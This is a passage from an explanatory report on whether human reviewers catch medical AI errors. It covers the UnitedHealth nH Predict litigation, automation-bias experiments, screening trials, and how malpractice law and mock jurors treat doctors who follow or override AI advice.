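In the UnitedHealth case, the alleged problem is pressure on the reviewers. A program called nH Predict compares a patient with similar past patients and estimates how much care they will need after leaving the hospital. In 2022, UnitedHealth covered about 19 days of rehabilitation for Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old with a broken leg and ankle, then stopped paying. Lokken's family paid for nearly a year of care until Lokken died, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* (2026) by Wendell Potter, a former insurance executive and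 critic of the industry.

The plaintiffs say that UnitedHealth used the program in place of physicians and threatened to fire employees who departed from it. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, the health news outlet STAT reported that internal documents set a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1 percent of the program's projection. On a 20-day stay, 1 percent is about five hours, so the goal presumably applied to averages over many patients. Even so, employees with that goal could not depart from the program often. By the reasoning in SCHUFA, the projection would then look much like the decision itself, even if a person signed the letter.

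UnitedHealth disputes this. Its subsidiary Optum says the tool only helps inform providers and families about the care a patient may need, and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the plan's terms, according to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*.

The evidence doesn't support critics' frequent claim that nH Predict has a 90 percent error rate. The complaint alleges that patients won over 90 percent of their appeals, but Potter notes that, according to the complaint, only about 0.2 percent of patients appealed. Out of 10,000 denials, that would be 20 appeals and about 18 reversals, with no information about the other 9,980. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the true error rate could be far lower. But if so few patients appeal, appeals can't correct many wrongful denials.

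In the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), Judge John Tunheim allowed two of the seven claims against UnitedHealth to proceed, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith that accompanies it. UnitedHealth's documents said that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" make the decisions. Federal Medicare law overrode the other five claims, including negligence per se, which treats breaking a safety law as carelessness. Tunheim also excused the plaintiffs from finishing Medicare's four-stage appeal process. They alleged that UnitedHealth issued a new denial whenever a patient won, and paid the few cases that got near the end so that none would reach a court.

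The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), issued on March 9, requires UnitedHealth to produce documents about whether it designed nH Predict to replace physicians' decisions, how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff who made care recommendations, and what its internal AI board knew. UnitedHealth does not have to produce the source code or data. The order cites a Senate staff report's finding that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using the program. The timing is suggestive but doesn't prove that the program caused the increase. The order expressly leaves for later the question of whether nH Predict made coverage decisions.

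In the latest ruling, on September 1, 2026, the court let UnitedHealth add a defense to its answer (*Minute Entry*, 2026). *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) identifies it as the filed-rate defense, which generally stops courts from awarding damages that would in effect change a price filed with a regulator. The defense could matter a good deal because the plaintiffs argue that customers overpaid for their insurance. In May, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins told the parties to be ready for trial around December 6, 2027 (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026), but some deadlines have moved since.

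The main surviving claims in both cases rest on the insurers' promises. UnitedHealth and Cigna had told customers that doctors or clinical staff would make the decisions, and an insurer could avoid such a lawsuit by not saying so. A statute like SB 1120 requires the plans it covers to have a human decide, whatever they tell customers. A court would still have to determine whether a doctor who signed a decision had actually considered the case, and the staff targets, disciplinary records and review times in these lawsuits are the kind of evidence that could settle that question.

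### Who pays when the review fails

The hospital in the missed-bleed example could comply with every rule that applied to it, and the patient could still bear the whole $5 million loss. If the hospital or the radiologist broke one of these rules, the usual penalty would be a fine paid to the government.

The main exception is the GDPR, which entitles people to compensation for damage caused by a violation, including a violation of Article 22. But this right covers harm from the unlawful use of personal data, and a radiologist who properly reviews a scan but misses a bleed has not violated Article 22. The AI Act has no compensation rule, so an injured person has to rely on other law, such as national negligence rules or the EU's new product liability directive.

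Review laws can affect compensation indirectly. In many US states, a patient can use the breach of a safety statute as evidence, or even proof, of negligence, so a Texas radiologist who never checked the AI's records would be in a weaker position. The same laws can also help the developer. If a statute gives the final decision to a clinician, the developer can argue that the clinician's judgment came between its software and the injury. The license terms in *Sampson v. HeartWise* helped the developer in a similar way.

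Illinois law comes closest to establishing who pays when the software errs. A therapist who uses AI keeps "full responsibility" for its output, but the statute doesn't specify whether a therapist who has to compensate a client can recover any of the money from the developer.

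## Whether human reviewers catch the software's errors

A law can require a qualified person to review the software's output, but this protects the patient only if that person notices errors. To test whether doctors notice them, researchers give them cases with known answers, make the software's suggestion wrong in some, and count how often the doctors follow the wrong suggestions. Many do, including experienced ones. Yet in large trials, doctors who use software often do better overall than doctors who don't, because the software is usually right and its help in most cases can outweigh the harm from its errors.

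### Wrong suggestions and missed findings

In the best-known experiment, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists use the standard scale to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. Each mammogram came with a rating that the radiologists thought was from a new AI system, but the researchers had made it up. The first 10 ratings were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

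| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of this research, Sánchez (2026) cautions that software in clinical use makes far fewer errors than 12 in 40, and that no patient depended on the readings. It is unclear which way these differences bias the result. Radiologists may take more care with real patients, but they also have less reason to be suspicious of software that makes one bad suggestion in every few hundred scans than of software that has just made several.

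In the missed-bleed example the software reported nothing, which is a different kind of error. The closest evidence is an eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes, in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service (NHS) read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers the AI missed, the readers found a median of 71 percent without the prompts and 39 percent with them. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

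Experience sometimes fully protects reviewers from being misled by the software's errors. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called the scan normal in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without AI. Very experienced readers called it normal in 19 of 30 readings with or without AI.

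It is harder to tell whether reviewers catch errors in ordinary practice, where nobody has planted errors to check against. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced software that looks for blood clots in the lungs. At first they rejected 30 percent of the clots it reported, and by the second year only 12 percent. They may have learned when to trust the software, or they may have stopped checking. Later scans don't settle who was right when the two disagreed. When a radiologist had diagnosed a clot that the software hadn't, radiologist and software agreed that 54 percent of the follow-up scans within 30 days showed no clot. The first diagnosis could have been wrong, or treatment could have cleared the clot.

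### Explanations, training and citations

One proposed remedy is for the software to show its reasons. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested this on 457 US hospital clinicians, who diagnosed the cause of breathing failure in written cases with chest X-rays. Without AI they were right 73.0 percent of the time. Predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered this by 11.3 percentage points. When the model also highlighted the parts of the X-ray it had relied on, the loss was still 9.1 points, and the small improvement could have been due to chance. Written explanations may be worse. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions, cites a study in which explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though they contained a fair number of errors.

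Training is another remedy. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Half the doctors got its real recommendations, and the other half got recommendations with serious errors planted in three of the six cases. About 70 percent of the doctors in each group consulted them, according to NEJM Clinician. The average score was 84.9 percent with the real recommendations and 73.3 percent with the flawed ones, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the gap came entirely from the three flawed cases, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower. The trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, so the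 course may have helped somewhat, but it clearly didn't solve the problem.

Citations should help more, since a doctor can check them. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered questions alone, then saw an AI's answer with its sources and decided whether to change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. They corrected 110 wrong answers but replaced 23 right ones with wrong ones.

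In 48 decisions, the doctor's first answer was right and the AI's was wrong. Doctors kept their answer in 23 of 25 decisions when they saw no support for the AI's answer in its sources, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one source supported it. The numbers are small, but the pattern is worrying because a careful reviewer would read the sources.

Automation bias doesn't explain every mistake that reviewers share with software. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors conducted 260 simulated consultations. The AI ran in all of them, but its suggestions were hidden from the doctors in some. When its main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it 55.8 percent of the time if the suggestion was visible and 38.8 percent if it was hidden.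 The difference was not statistically significant, and one of the researchers works for the company that makes the software. Doctors matched even hidden suggestions because some cases mislead doctors and software in the same way, and a reviewer is unlikely to catch those errors however carefully they check.

### The Swedish mammography trial

The best evidence in favor of doctors working with software comes from a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the software sent mammograms with a low or intermediate risk score to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and gave the radiologists decision support.

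Gommers and colleagues published the final results in January 2026. Screening detected 80.5 percent of cancers with AI and 73.8 percent without it. In both arms, 98.5 percent of women without cancer were correctly cleared. Cancers that surfaced between screenings were slightly rarer with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76, but the difference could be due to chance. An earlier analysis found that radiologists' reading workload fell by 44 percent with AI.

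Because this trial used real patients and random assignment, it is much stronger evidence than the reader experiments about whether a screening program should use the software. But it doesn't show how often the radiologists caught cancers the software missed. Radiologists in the AI arm could have caught very few of these and still found more cancers than the other arm, if the software pointed out enough cancers they would otherwise have overlooked.

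### Software alone and software with a doctor

If the software is better than the doctor, a doctor who reviews its work may make the result worse. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarizes a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, not all of them medical. People with AI did better than people alone, but on average they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better. The combination did 0.46 standard deviations better than the human alone when the human was better than the AI, but 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

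Three medical studies show the same ordering. Ethan Goh and colleagues (2024) had 50 physicians work through difficult written cases, with or without GPT-4. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) used the same cases with 70 physicians and a version of GPT-4 that compared its own assessment with the doctor's. *RareLens* (2026) measured how often doctors and an AI system handled rare-disease cases correctly from start to finish.

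| Study | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 82% or 85%, depending on who went first | 87% to 90% |
| *RareLens* | 0.8% | 10.0% | 21.3% |

In the Everett trial, the gap between the AI alone and the doctors using it could have been due to chance. The cases were also written descriptions, so somebody had already examined the patient and chosen what to record. But GPT-4 is much weaker than current models, and if the meta-analysis is right, doctors will find it harder to add anything as the software improves.

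Doctors can also trust the software too little. In a study of 227 radiologists that Pranav Rajpurkar presented at the *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, the radiologists read chest X-rays no better on average with AI help, because they gave its output too little weight.

Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, used past NHS mammograms from 45,602 women to test Google's software in place of the second of two human readers. Pairs of human readers settled the cases that needed arbitration. They cleared roughly 3,900 healthy women whom the software or the first reader would have called back, but they also overruled the software on 93 women who had cancer or developed it later. These 93 decisions were partly excusable, because in 36 of the 84 cases where the researchers knew the cancer's position, the software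 had marked the wrong spot.

The human check saved thousands of women a worrying recall, but it also missed some cancers that doctors could perhaps have treated earlier. Whether it did more good than harm depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

### What review achieves in 10,000 head scans

The missed-bleed example, with invented numbers, can show how much review achieves and how much work it takes. A hospital runs 10,000 head scans through the software, and 100 of them show a bleed. The software flags 95 and misses 5. A radiologist reviews every scan and catches 2 of the 5, so the doctors who decide on treatment aren't told about the other 3.

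The radiologist can't go straight to the five missed bleeds, because they look like ordinary negative results. Suppose the software also raises false alarms on 5 percent of the 9,900 scans without a bleed, or 495 scans. It then flags 590 scans and leaves 9,410 unflagged, of which 1 in 1,882 has a bleed. Reviewing all 10,000 scans at three minutes each takes 500 hours. About 470 of those hours are spent on unflagged scans, or 235 hours for each bleed caught. Reviewing only the flagged scans would take under 30 hours and could clear most of the false alarms, but it would catch none of the missed bleeds.

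Even so, 235 hours may be worth paying for. At $250 an hour, each catch costs about $59,000, and the patient in the example lost $5 million. If one missed bleed in 50 led to a loss that large, the average loss per missed bleed would be $100,000, which is more than a catch costs.

That assumes the review does no harm. If the radiologist wrongly dismisses 2 of the software's 95 correct flags, as the NHS arbitrators did with some correct recalls, 5 bleeds are missed, the same number as with no review. The radiologist would still have ruled out many false alarms, and a false alarm could keep a stroke patient from getting a drug they need.

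The result also depends heavily on the catch rate. Two out of five is 40 percent, close to the 39 percent that the NHS readers in the eye-tracking study caught with AI prompts. Without prompts they caught 71 percent, and at that rate the radiologist would catch three or four of the five.

### Loss of skill

The catch rate could also fall over time if doctors who rely on software get worse at finding abnormalities themselves. The evidence that they do comes mainly from colonoscopy, where software marks possible polyps on the video while the doctor examines the bowel.

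In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors in Poland performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after their clinics introduced it. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4 percent of the colonoscopies before and 22.4 percent after. The study had no control group, so a change in the mix of patients could explain some or all of the drop.

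*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) did not find that doctors in Norway got worse at finding polyps after a period of using AI. The study followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after that period. Experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 millimeters in 28.3 percent of colonoscopies before and 27.2 percent after. For less experienced doctors, the rate went from 31.9 to 36.3 percent. Neither change was significant after adjustment.

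The Norwegian study had a preplanned comparison and followed the same doctors for longer, so it deserves at least as much weight as the Polish one. But it was too small to rule out a moderate loss of skill among the experienced doctors. Neither study covers doctors who trained with the software from the start and may never have acquired the skill.

### Green's objection to oversight requirements

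Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, thinks laws requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021, journal version 2022), Green examined 41 policies and found two flaws. The policies rely on people to oversee software, which the evidence suggests people can't do reliably. They also make it easier for agencies to adopt bad software, because agencies can answer objections by saying that a human will check it. When the software causes harm, the blame shifts to the person who was checking.

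Green proposes that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public should then be able to review that justification.

Sánchez describes a medical case that fits this argument. Hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model before anyone independent had evaluated it. The model warns clinicians of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases and that about 88 percent of its alerts were false. Clinicians who saw the alerts one patient at a time couldn't have measured these error rates.

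The experiments only partly support Green's first claim. Reviewers often fail, but Chanda's doctors kept their correct answer in 31 of 48 cases where the AI was wrong, and the NHS arbitrators removed thousands of false alarms. The claim about legitimizing bad software is harder to test, because it depends on whether agencies and hospitals would have refused the software without the promise of a human check.

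### Reading before seeing the software's answer

A common reply to Green is that reviewers fail because of how hospitals organize the work, and that organizing it better can restore real checking. The simplest change is for the doctor to record an opinion before seeing the software's. A radiologist who has already looked for a bleed can't cut that search short because the software found none.

The evidence that doctors reach more accurate final answers if they answer before seeing the AI's opinion is weak. In the Everett trial, doctors who went first scored 82 percent and doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85 percent, a difference that could be chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who went first did significantly worse, by 8.9 points. The AI's opinion may not have been independent, because judging by the transcripts, it seems to have drawn on the doctor's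 answer despite instructions to analyze the case first. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* summarizes a meta-analysis of 52 studies, which found that clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when the clinician and the AI worked one after the other. Chanda's doctors all answered first, yet they gave up a correct answer in 17 of the 48 cases.

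But reading first also leaves a record of what the doctor thought without the software's help. The hospital can use such records to measure how often its reviewers catch errors, and the doctor can give the patient a first-hand explanation. The order of reading may also affect how jurors judge the doctor.

The doctor's first opinion is safer if the doctor can't simply drop it. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and any mammogram that the AI scored above a set threshold went to a group discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. The AI's score could add a mammogram to the discussion but couldn't cancel a radiologist's flag. The same rule for the head-scan software would keep any bleed the radiologist spotted on the list, whatever the software reported.

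Another option is to warn doctors when the advice looks doubtful. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 doctors trained in using AI got ChatGPT's recommendations for six cases, with errors planted in three of them. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on assessments by three other AI models. Those doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others. But the other models did much of the checking in the doctors' place, and this checking would miss any error those models shared.

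Rajpurkar would go further and have the AI read the cases it is confident about, leaving the rest to doctors. This could save a lot of time, but no radiologist would look at a scan if the software was confident that it showed no bleed.

Having radiologists read scans independently of the software saves much less time, and hospitals often buy the software to save time. In the hospital system that Goldsmith-Pinkham studied, the number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled. A hospital that counts on a similar increase will find it hard to have every scan read independently.

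## When a clinician is liable for following or overriding the software

To hold the radiologist in the missed-bleed example liable, the patient must prove malpractice, meaning negligence by a professional. Few precedents involve AI, so courts will mostly have to apply the ordinary rules. According to Colorado Lawyer's *AI-Assisted Decision-Making and Emerging Tort Liability*, AI tools don't change the basic framework, and the central question is now how people used the software.

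### The four elements in the missed-bleed example

The patient has to show that duty, breach, causation and damage are each more likely than not. Duty and damage are easy to show here. A radiologist who reads a patient's scan owes that patient a duty of care even if the two never meet, and the damage is the permanent injury and the $5 million in losses it caused.

Breach is harder to decide. The court compares the radiologist with a competent radiologist in the same circumstances. Jurors can't read CT scans, so each side calls expert witnesses on whether a competent colleague would have seen the bleed. The extreme cases are easy to judge. A radiologist who signed the report without opening the images was almost certainly negligent, while one who studied them and missed a bleed that several experts also missed almost certainly wasn't.

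In intermediate cases, the result may depend on whether the radiologist is compared with a competent radiologist working alone or one using the software. If missed bleeds are like the missed cancers in the NHS eye-tracking study, most radiologists working alone would have caught this bleed, and most using the software would have missed it. The radiologist would then look careless compared with those working alone, but not compared with those using the software. The phrase "same circumstances" favors comparison with radiologists using the software, since the software was part of the circumstances. But the patient's lawyer could reply that the radiologist was there to check the software, and that failing to check it isn't reasonable just because many colleagues also fail.

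To prove causation, the patient must show that the injury would not have happened if the radiologist had reported the bleed. Most of it would probably have been avoided, because the doctors would not have given the clot-dissolving drug. But the patient was bleeding before anyone read the scan. If that first bleed would have caused $1 million of the losses even with perfect care, the patient can recover at most $4 million from the radiologist. The software's error doesn't excuse the radiologist, because an injury can have more than one legal cause.

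### The eight cases in Price, Gerke and Cohen

The best-known analysis of following and overriding AI is *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019). Its example is an AI system that recommends a drug dose for a woman with ovarian cancer. The scenarios vary by whether the recommended dose matches standard care, whether it is right for this patient, and whether the doctor follows it. Overriding advice to give the standard dose means giving a nonstandard one, and vice versa.

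| AI's advice | Right for this patient? | Doctor's response | Patient harmed? | Doctor liable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard care | Yes | Follows | No | No |
| Standard care | Yes | Overrides | Yes | **Yes** |
| Standard care | No | Follows | Yes | No |
| Standard care | No | Overrides | No | No |
| Nonstandard care | Yes | Follows | No | No |
| Nonstandard care | Yes | Overrides | Yes | No |
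| Nonstandard care | No | Follows | Yes | **Yes** |
| Nonstandard care | No | Overrides | No | No |

The doctor is liable in only two of the eight cases, both of which involve nonstandard care that harmed the patient. For a given treatment, the AI's advice doesn't affect liability. A doctor who gives the standard dose isn't liable even if the AI correctly warned that it would fail. According to Ridley's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*, Price and colleagues concluded that the safest way to use medical AI was as a "confirmatory tool". They saw this as a problem, because software that only confirms what doctors already do can't improve care much.

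A later economic model also predicted that doctors would use AI for confirmation, but for a different reason. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Liability Concerns* (2023) describes the model, by Dai and colleagues, in which doctors overuse AI when they expect it to agree with them. In uncertain cases they have a reason to avoid it, because consulting it and then departing from its advice could expose them to a lawsuit. If the model is right, the risk of liability would discourage doctors from using AI when they most need a second opinion.

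The table works better for treatment than for diagnosis. Doctors can look up the standard dose of a drug, but "no bleed" is neither a standard nor a nonstandard answer, because the standard for a head scan is to read it with reasonable care. The table therefore can't settle the missed-bleed example, where the dispute is whether the radiologist took reasonable care.

### How the standard of care has moved

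The results in the table hold only while standard care doesn't include following the AI. If competent doctors come to rely on a particular tool, a doctor who overrides its correct advice could be liable, and one who follows its wrong advice could have a good defense. The defense will probably come first, because many US states protect a doctor who follows the practice of a respectable minority of the profession. A doctor who relies on AI therefore doesn't have to wait for a majority to do so. The same rule protects doctors who keep to the older practice.

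Sánchez wrote in 2026 that using medical AI is not yet customary and that failing to use it is not yet negligent. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims for the NHS in England, updated its guidance in September 2026. The guidance describes AI as a support for clinical judgment, not a substitute for it, "unless explicitly authorised otherwise". Sánchez also cites an opinion article from the same month, which reported that NHS Resolution had received its first claims identifying AI as a possible factor in the harm, and that the General Medical Council, Britain's medical regulator, had received complaints about doctors misusing AI.

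Courts traditionally measured doctors against the customary practice of their profession, but some US states now ask what a reasonable physician would have done. A doctor who ignores good software is not liable under the customary test as long as most colleagues ignore it too, but under the newer test a jury could find that the whole profession was too slow to adopt it. In an early example, *Helling v. Carey* (1974), Washington State's highest court held two eye doctors negligent for not giving a simple glaucoma test to a patient under 40, although the profession didn't routinely test people that young. Few courts have gone as far since, but a patient could make a similar argument if the hospital owned software that the radiologist never opened.

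### Bolam, Bolitho and the more accurate machine

Berz (2026) argues in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* that, under English law, a doctor who declines to defer to a machine more accurate than the average doctor does not breach the duty of care unless several other conditions hold. The argument relies on two tests that English courts use to judge doctors.

In *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), a hospital gave a patient electroconvulsive therapy without relaxant drugs or physical restraint, and the convulsions caused severe injuries. Doctors disagreed at the time about whether those precautions were wise, and the hospital won. Under the Bolam test, which comes from this case, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what they did as proper, even if other doctors would have done something else.

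On its own, Bolam would let the profession set its own standard. In *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), the House of Lords held that the medical opinion must also have a logical basis. A child had died after doctors failed to insert a breathing tube, and the court found the reasons for not inserting one defensible. The requirement has counted against doctors in other cases, such as *Marriott v West Midlands Health Authority* (1999), where a family doctor had not sent a patient with a head injury back to the hospital. The risk of a serious problem was small, but the court found the decision indefensible because the harm would have been so grave.

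If a respectable group of radiologists refuses to use head-scan software, Bolam protects a radiologist who does the same. But if good trials show that the software prevents deaths and the hospital already has it, a patient could argue under Bolitho that the refusal is illogical.

Berz thinks that argument should succeed only if four conditions hold:

- the law permits the use of the software, which includes regulatory approval and the patient's informed consent;
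- a body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which evaluates treatments for the NHS, has endorsed it, or its use has become ordinary professional practice;
- doctors have enough information about its purpose, data and limits to judge when to use it;
- for a duty to follow a particular result, the doctor can understand in clinical terms why the software produced it.

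When the conditions hold, a doctor who overrides the software or doesn't use it has to explain why. A good reason might be that the patient was unlike the people the developer tested the software on, but general unease about AI would not be enough.

Other scholars expect the law to be more demanding. In a 2019 article quoted by Berz, Michael Froomkin and colleagues predicted that malpractice law would require the use of demonstrably superior machines in some fields of diagnosis.

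Berz's best argument against an automatic duty to follow the software is that accuracy figures are averages over many patients. Software can be more accurate than doctors overall and still be worse for patients with rare conditions or from groups that were scarce in its training data. A doctor with good reason to think a patient falls into either category should be free to override the software.

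Berz explains that negligence law holds every doctor to the standard of a competent practitioner and makes no allowance for one who falls below it. Berz also argues that, because doctors differ in skill, a patient would have to show the software was better than the particular doctor. That argument is less convincing given the legal standard. It is more natural to ask whether a competent doctor, knowing what was known about the software, would have deferred to it. An unusually skilled doctor could still cite their own record as a reason for overriding it.

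The requirement that doctors understand each result is also open to doubt, since doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing exactly how they work. Berz replies that drugs have to pass trials with clear standards, while AI products often don't. That is a good reason to demand better trials but a weaker one to demand explanations. Some software now has such trials, as the Swedish mammography trial showed. Berz suggests highlighting the parts of an image that influenced the result as one aid to understanding, but in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues this barely reduced the harm from a biased model.

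### Following advice that turns out to be wrong

Berz also imagines a clinician who uses a tool for detecting brain tumors early. The tool misses a tumor, the clinician orders no further tests, and the harm is irreversible by the time anyone finds the tumor. If NICE had recommended the tool, relying on it would normally count as reasonable practice. This protection weakens if the clinician used the tool outside its intended purpose, ignored other evidence of a tumor, or used it on a type of patient for whom nobody had validated it. If the possible harm is grave and the clinician can't tell why the software produced its result, the clinician may have to investigate further.

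The radiologist in the missed-bleed example would therefore have a weak defense if the patient's symptoms suggested bleeding, or if the developer's instructions warned that the software often misses small bleeds. The software's purpose also matters. Berz distinguishes tools that improve diagnosis from tools that speed up work, for example by moving urgent scans to the front of the queue. A radiologist who reads a scan less carefully because a sorting program ranked it as low priority is relying on the program for something it wasn't built to do.

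Records could decide some of these cases, because English courts may resolve some of the uncertainty against a party that had a duty to keep records and didn't. In *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet Co* (2010), the court treated a worker's evidence of noise more favorably because the employer had failed to take noise measurements that the law required. In *Shawe-Lincoln v Neelakandan* (2012), the court drew no adverse inference from a missing call log because nobody had a duty to keep it.

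Berz thinks the same principles could apply to a hospital that didn't preserve the software's output. The EU AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months. Patients in England usually have three years to sue, so a hospital that kept logs for only the minimum period could lose the evidence before it needed it. The opinion article that Sánchez cites recommends that clinicians record in their notes a reason for accepting or rejecting the software's advice beyond the fact that the software gave it.

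### Mock jurors and missed findings

Juries hear most malpractice cases that go to trial in the United States, so researchers give members of the public invented cases to learn how jurors might react to AI. Michael Bernstein and colleagues published the best-known experiment in *NEJM AI* in June 2025. According to Brown University, more than 1,300 people judged a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed and another who had missed an abnormality in the chest of a patient who later died.

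The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions. The first didn't mention AI. In the other four, the AI had either found the abnormality or missed it too, and some participants also learned how often the AI was wrong.

A second experiment, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, reused the brain-bleed case with 282 new participants. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* explains that in both versions the AI flagged the scan, but the radiologist wrongly concluded that there was no bleed. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the flag. In the other, the radiologist read it twice, before and after seeing the flag.

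| What mock jurors learned about the missed brain bleed | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| *2025 experiment* | |
| No AI involved | just over 56% |
| AI missed it too | 50% |
| AI missed it too, and jurors learned how often its negative results are wrong | about 33% |
| AI flagged it | 72.9% |
| *2026 experiment* | |
| AI flagged it, and the radiologist read the scan once | nearly 75% |
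| AI flagged it, and the radiologist read the scan twice | 53% |

In the lung cancer case, 78.7 percent sided with the plaintiff when the AI had flagged the cancer, according to *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026).

The missed-bleed example matches the second row, because the software also missed the bleed. The radiologist gains little from agreeing with it. With at most a few hundred people in each group, the gap between 56 and 50 percent could be due to chance. Overriding a correct flag hurts a radiologist much more than agreeing helps, because the share of jurors who side with the patient is about 17 percentage points higher than when there is no AI.

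This "AI penalty", as Bernstein calls it, isn't necessarily unfair. A flag is a warning to look again, and missing a bleed after a warning is worse than missing it without one. How much worse depends on how often the warnings are right. In the hospital with 10,000 head scans, 495 of the 590 flags were false alarms, so a radiologist who dismissed every flag would be right 84 percent of the time. Jurors who don't know this may think the radiologist ignored near-certain evidence.

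Fewer jurors sided with the patient when they learned the AI's error rate. Bernstein thinks people tend to assume AI is always right, and have more sympathy for radiologists who contradict it once they know it isn't. This makes sense when the AI flagged the bleed, but it doesn't explain why support for the patient fell from a half to a third when the radiologist had agreed with the AI. Perhaps those jurors concluded that the bleed was hard to see, or that the radiologist had sensibly trusted software that was rarely wrong.

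The effect of reading twice is also hard to interpret. It lowered the share of jurors siding with the patient to roughly the level without AI, though comparing two experiments is imprecise. The radiologist missed the bleed both times, so the second reading did not help the patient. The jurors may have rewarded visible effort, which isn't irrational, since negligence concerns care and not results. But evidence that reading first makes doctors more accurate is weak, so a hospital could adopt double reading and lower its doctors' legal risk without catching many more bleeds.

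### Mock jurors and treatment advice

Older experiments test the Price table directly. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), a nationally representative sample of about 2,000 US adults each read one version of the ovarian cancer case. The AI recommended either the standard dose of 900 milligrams or a nonstandard dose of 4,500, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. The patient came to harm in every version. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision, so a higher rating means less risk of liability.

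Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with 1,202 US adults and added 248 German physicians and 1,358 German laypeople. In Germany, judges decide malpractice cases and rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, so physicians' opinions matter more there than jurors' would.

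| AI's advice and doctor's decision | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German physicians, 2023–24 | German laypeople, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Nonstandard dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | about 6.1 | 4.80 |
| Nonstandard dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

In 2020, participants rated accepting the AI's nonstandard dose as slightly more reasonable than rejecting it, and in the later samples the two ratings did not differ significantly. These results conflict with the reasoning of Price and colleagues, which implies that a doctor who accepts a nonstandard recommendation and harms the patient should fare much worse than one who rejects it and gives standard care. Tobia and colleagues concluded that people give weight both to standard care and to the AI's advice. A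 doctor who gave nonstandard care when the AI recommended standard care went against both, and got the lowest average rating in every group.

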